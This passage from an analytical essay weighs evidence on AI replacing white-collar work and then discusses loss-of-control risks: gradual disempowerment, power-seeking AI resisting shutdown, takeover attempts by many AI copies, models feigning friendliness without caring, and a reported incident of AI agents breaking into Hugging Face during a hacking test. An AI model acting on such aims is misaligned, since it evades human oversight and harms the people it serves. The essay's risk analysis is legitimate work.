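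Remote work is the main rival explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out (also in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment* reports that young graduates' unemployment has risen from 3.1% to 3.7% since the pandemic, and that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Remote work would then account for about 0.4 percentage points. Fairlie and Wu also found some link with remote work. But the gap in the payroll data remains when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors control for remote work, and it has kept widening. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

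If firms do stop training beginners, they will run short of experts later, because the senior engineers of 2045 are today's juniors. Askitas worries about this loss of entry-level training, but an employer has little reason to train beginners when a rival can then hire them. Firms may be betting that they won't need senior engineers by 2045.

### More code, and not much more software

Employment can stay steady even as AI does a growing share of the tasks, if the tasks left to people limit how much work gets finished. Programming is the clearest case. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

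Such a difference doesn't require much unautomated work. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while people do everything else at their old speed. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of the original, and the number of releases rises by 30%. If AI wrote the code instantly, releases would still rise by only 56%. These shares are invented to fit the result, and more activity is not the same as more speed, but the calculation shows why a large gain on one task can add so little to overall output.

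The slow part may well be checking the code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an editor in which AI writes much of the code, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code remained more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checks, and these problems slowed later work. The paper describes quality assurance as a major bottleneck. The downloads suggest another, since someone has to decide what is worth building and users have limited attention for new software.

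Economic data of this kind shows, after a delay, what firms do with the AI they have. It refutes the claim that AI has already replaced most office workers. It is a poor guide to what AI systems can do, because firms can be slow to use a capable machine and can also stop hiring because they expect one that never arrives. Infobae quotes the economist Anders Humlum as saying that the firms spending most on AI are also hiring the most. AI may make their workers more valuable, or growing firms may simply buy more of everything.

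A better test of full replacement would follow firms that remove people from a whole process, including checking the work and deciding what to do. If customers, auditors and courts found no fall in quality several years later, that would be strong evidence that AI can fully replace people in those jobs, though the water pipes would need a longer test.

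## What the answer changes about the risk of losing control

If AI fully replaced human cognitive work, people could lose influence as well as jobs, because those whose work is no longer needed may find it hard to make anyone listen to them. Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future this way. In other catastrophe scenarios, AI is much less capable overall. It might be very good at a few dangerous things, or people might trust it despite its bad judgment.

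### Influence that comes from being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without any AI system attacking them. In outline, their argument has four steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human work and consent.
2. AI removes that need.
3. Competition punishes anyone who keeps people in roles that machines fill better.
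4. Human influence therefore shrinks, even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions can't run without people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

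The main evidence for this step comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and so can ignore their citizens. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Being needed protects people only if they are also free to withhold their work. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, but those people did not have that freedom.

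How much replacement the second step requires depends on the institution. Wages would disappear entirely only if machines also did manual work, so even if AI fully replaced cognitive work, manual workers such as plumbers could still strike. A government could stop depending on its soldiers and police much sooner, because machines that watch and fight don't need to be able to teach a class or negotiate a contract. Culture requires the least replacement, because AI only has to produce entertainment and companionship that people choose over the human kind. Kulveit and colleagues add that an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, and that this limit would weaken if AI systems could keep the ideology going.

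A lasting gap in machine judgement would keep some people necessary, but perhaps very few. An engineer who signs the plans for fifty cities has bargaining power that the engineers she replaced have lost. The gap would protect the public only if the work it preserved employed many people.

Competition can lead firms to replace workers before AI matches people at everything, since a firm will replace its purchasing staff once AI does their job better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and families may also stop paying for training they expect AI to make worthless soon, which would leave people less capable and make AI look better by comparison.

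The loss of influence in the last step could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people grow richer while machines make a growing share of the decisions. In the absolute case, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. That would require AI to run nearly the whole economy, including mines and power stations. A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

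### Whether everyone would lose

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument doesn't show how all of humanity would lose control. Wages may vanish, but some people will own the machines and receive the income. If AI systems are aligned, meaning they do what their users want, they can invest that income well and warn their owners of any danger. The leaders of a few states and companies would see their own loss of power coming and have strong reasons to stop it. The essay therefore concludes that power would probably end up with a small group of people. Its rough guess is that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as aligned AI leaving everybody powerless.

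Duvenaud replies that seeing a disaster coming doesn't always help people prevent it. His example in the 80,000 Hours interview is a world war that everyone can see coming, when even efforts to prevent it add to the danger. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that was entirely on their side, because it would help them organise against the government. In a separate written exchange, Duvenaud accepts that AI aligned with its designers might be sufficient, but worries that competition on many levels would still make races to the bottom hard to avoid.

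This reply is more convincing when applied to millions of citizens than to a few dozen leaders, who can bargain with one another repeatedly. But if the objection is right, most people still lose their influence. The objection affects who would be in control more than it affects an ordinary office worker's prospects.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects on sociological grounds that such scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest and political conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop this process, and they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this doesn't settle the outcome. But resistance is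 likely to work best early, because a strike is effective only while employers still need the strikers.

### A system with aims of its own

In the better-known account of catastrophe, an AI system takes control on purpose because its aims conflict with people's. The system doesn't have to hate anyone to do this, because whatever its aims are, it will usually achieve more of them if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

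In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside and examine another reason to expect power-hungry AI. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between AI systems is a form of natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich think the process is more like domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want, which can include obedience. Karpathy's list of the pressures on language models fits this comparison, since it includes pleasing users but not staying alive. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if very capable systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, selection could favour those that resist being switched off.

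An AI system would need a long time to take control from people who resist, and then to keep it. It would have to recover from setbacks and predict how governments would respond, and people could shut it down if they discovered even one step. METR's time horizons are only a rough guide to whether a system could do this, because METR's tasks don't include an opponent. A lasting limit on how far ahead AI systems can plan would reduce the risk considerably if the limit were low enough, but a thirty-year limit would not stop a system that needed only six months.

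Even a low limit on AI ability would leave some risk of losing control. Many copies of a system could try to take control, and if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would be more alert after a failure. A group of people could also supply the long-term plan and use AI for the parts it does well.

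AI systems can cause serious harm without taking over or coming close to fully replacing human cognitive work. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills the month before. Even the leading AI systems that year still failed at most ordinary freelance projects.

### Different origins and unfamiliar values

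The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also start from the fact that evolution made human minds and training makes AI, but they conclude that AI will have unfamiliar values, not that it will stay less able than people. They make this argument in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that people care about friendship and honesty because of particular features of human evolution. Our ancestors needed allies, and looking like a good friend helped them survive. The genome was far too small to hold a complete guide to deceiving others, so the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them good friends. Training adjusts billions of weights directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it needs that shortcut less. A model can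 learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming loyal, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference in origins may explain a weakness in AI models' abilities, but they expect the weakness to be temporary. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it performs at most around 500 steps in sequence before producing each token. They suggest, as a "wild guess", that such models make up for shallow thinking by remembering a vast number of patterns. By August 2025, newer models seemed less shallow to them.

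A difference in origin shows only that two minds might differ, so the same premise can support two conclusions. One is that AI will always lack some ability, which follows only if no training can supply it. The other is that AI will have unfamiliar values, which follows only if training doesn't select human values from all the others that would produce the same behaviour.

The added claim about values is easier to defend. When a model lacks an ability, its work tends to fail, and developers can then train it to do that work. Training may not correct a lack of friendliness in the same way, because friendly answers earn the same reward whether the model is friendly or has only learned what people approve of. This shows that a model could behave well without caring about people, but not that training will produce such a model.

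One of the two conclusions also raises the estimate of risk, and the other lowers it. A system with strange aims and poor abilities is fairly easy to stop. People who expect the weaknesses to disappear but the strange aims to remain, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, have the most reason to worry.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticises using evolution to predict what AI will do. Soares had introduced the term "sharp left turn" for a sudden leap in AI's abilities during which the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite how quickly, by evolutionary standards, humans pulled far ahead of other animals.

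Pope thinks this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, death wipes out everything the brain learned. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as evolution alone allowed. AI developers don't train a model for billions of steps and then delete what it learned, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

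Pope makes a similar point about values. According to a common argument, evolution "trained" people to have offspring and they now use contraception, so AI will likewise abandon its developers' goals when its circumstances change. Pope replies that each human brain learns from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are the results of different training runs, rather than the same trained brain moved to a new environment.

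*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, says part of his account is misleading about evolutionary history. Some animals pass on what they learn, as when young songbirds copy the songs of adults. That makes the human leap harder to explain by culture alone, though it doesn't show that AI will make a similar one. Pope thinks AI could improve very quickly by another route, if it began to do much of the research on AI.

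Pope's criticism is effective against anyone who uses human history to predict how AI will develop. It is weaker against the argument about friendship, which relies on the differences between training and evolution, because Pope agrees that the two are very different. If he is right that evolution is no evidence that AI will turn against people, then we also can't use it to argue that AI will care about them.

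### Handing decisions to systems that judge badly

If AI systems continue to lack long-term judgement, a planned takeover would be less likely, but delegating decisions to them would create another danger. People might well delegate anyway, because deciding takes effort and a bad plan can look good for years. Each bad decision might be small, and the next one would build on it.

Mistakes would also coincide more often. A hospital that trains too few nurses may be able to hire from its neighbours, but if the same model advises every hospital in the country, they could all run short in the same year.

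*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. The resulting loss of influence is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain it. Their ability to regain it depends partly on whether anyone can still do the work, and delegation may erode the necessary skills. Jedlička's point about resistance applies here too, but people are more likely to resist a harm they can trace to a decision than a slow decline with many possible causes.

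The most direct data on delegation concern people's private lives. In *Who's in Charge* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

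In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than usual, so user satisfaction is a poor warning sign, at least in private chats. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it can't show how often a ministry or a company accepts bad advice. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic.

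Evidence on the quality of AI advice is mixed. AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as skilled people, but research agents have chosen poor lines of inquiry, and nobody has measured the results of AI decisions over twenty years. Organisations could learn more by recording how often their staff overrule an AI system and how those cases turn out. They could also have people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer, and compare the results over the following years. If the sample shows that the system is wrong in one case out of ten, and staff almost never overrule it, they have stopped checking its answers.
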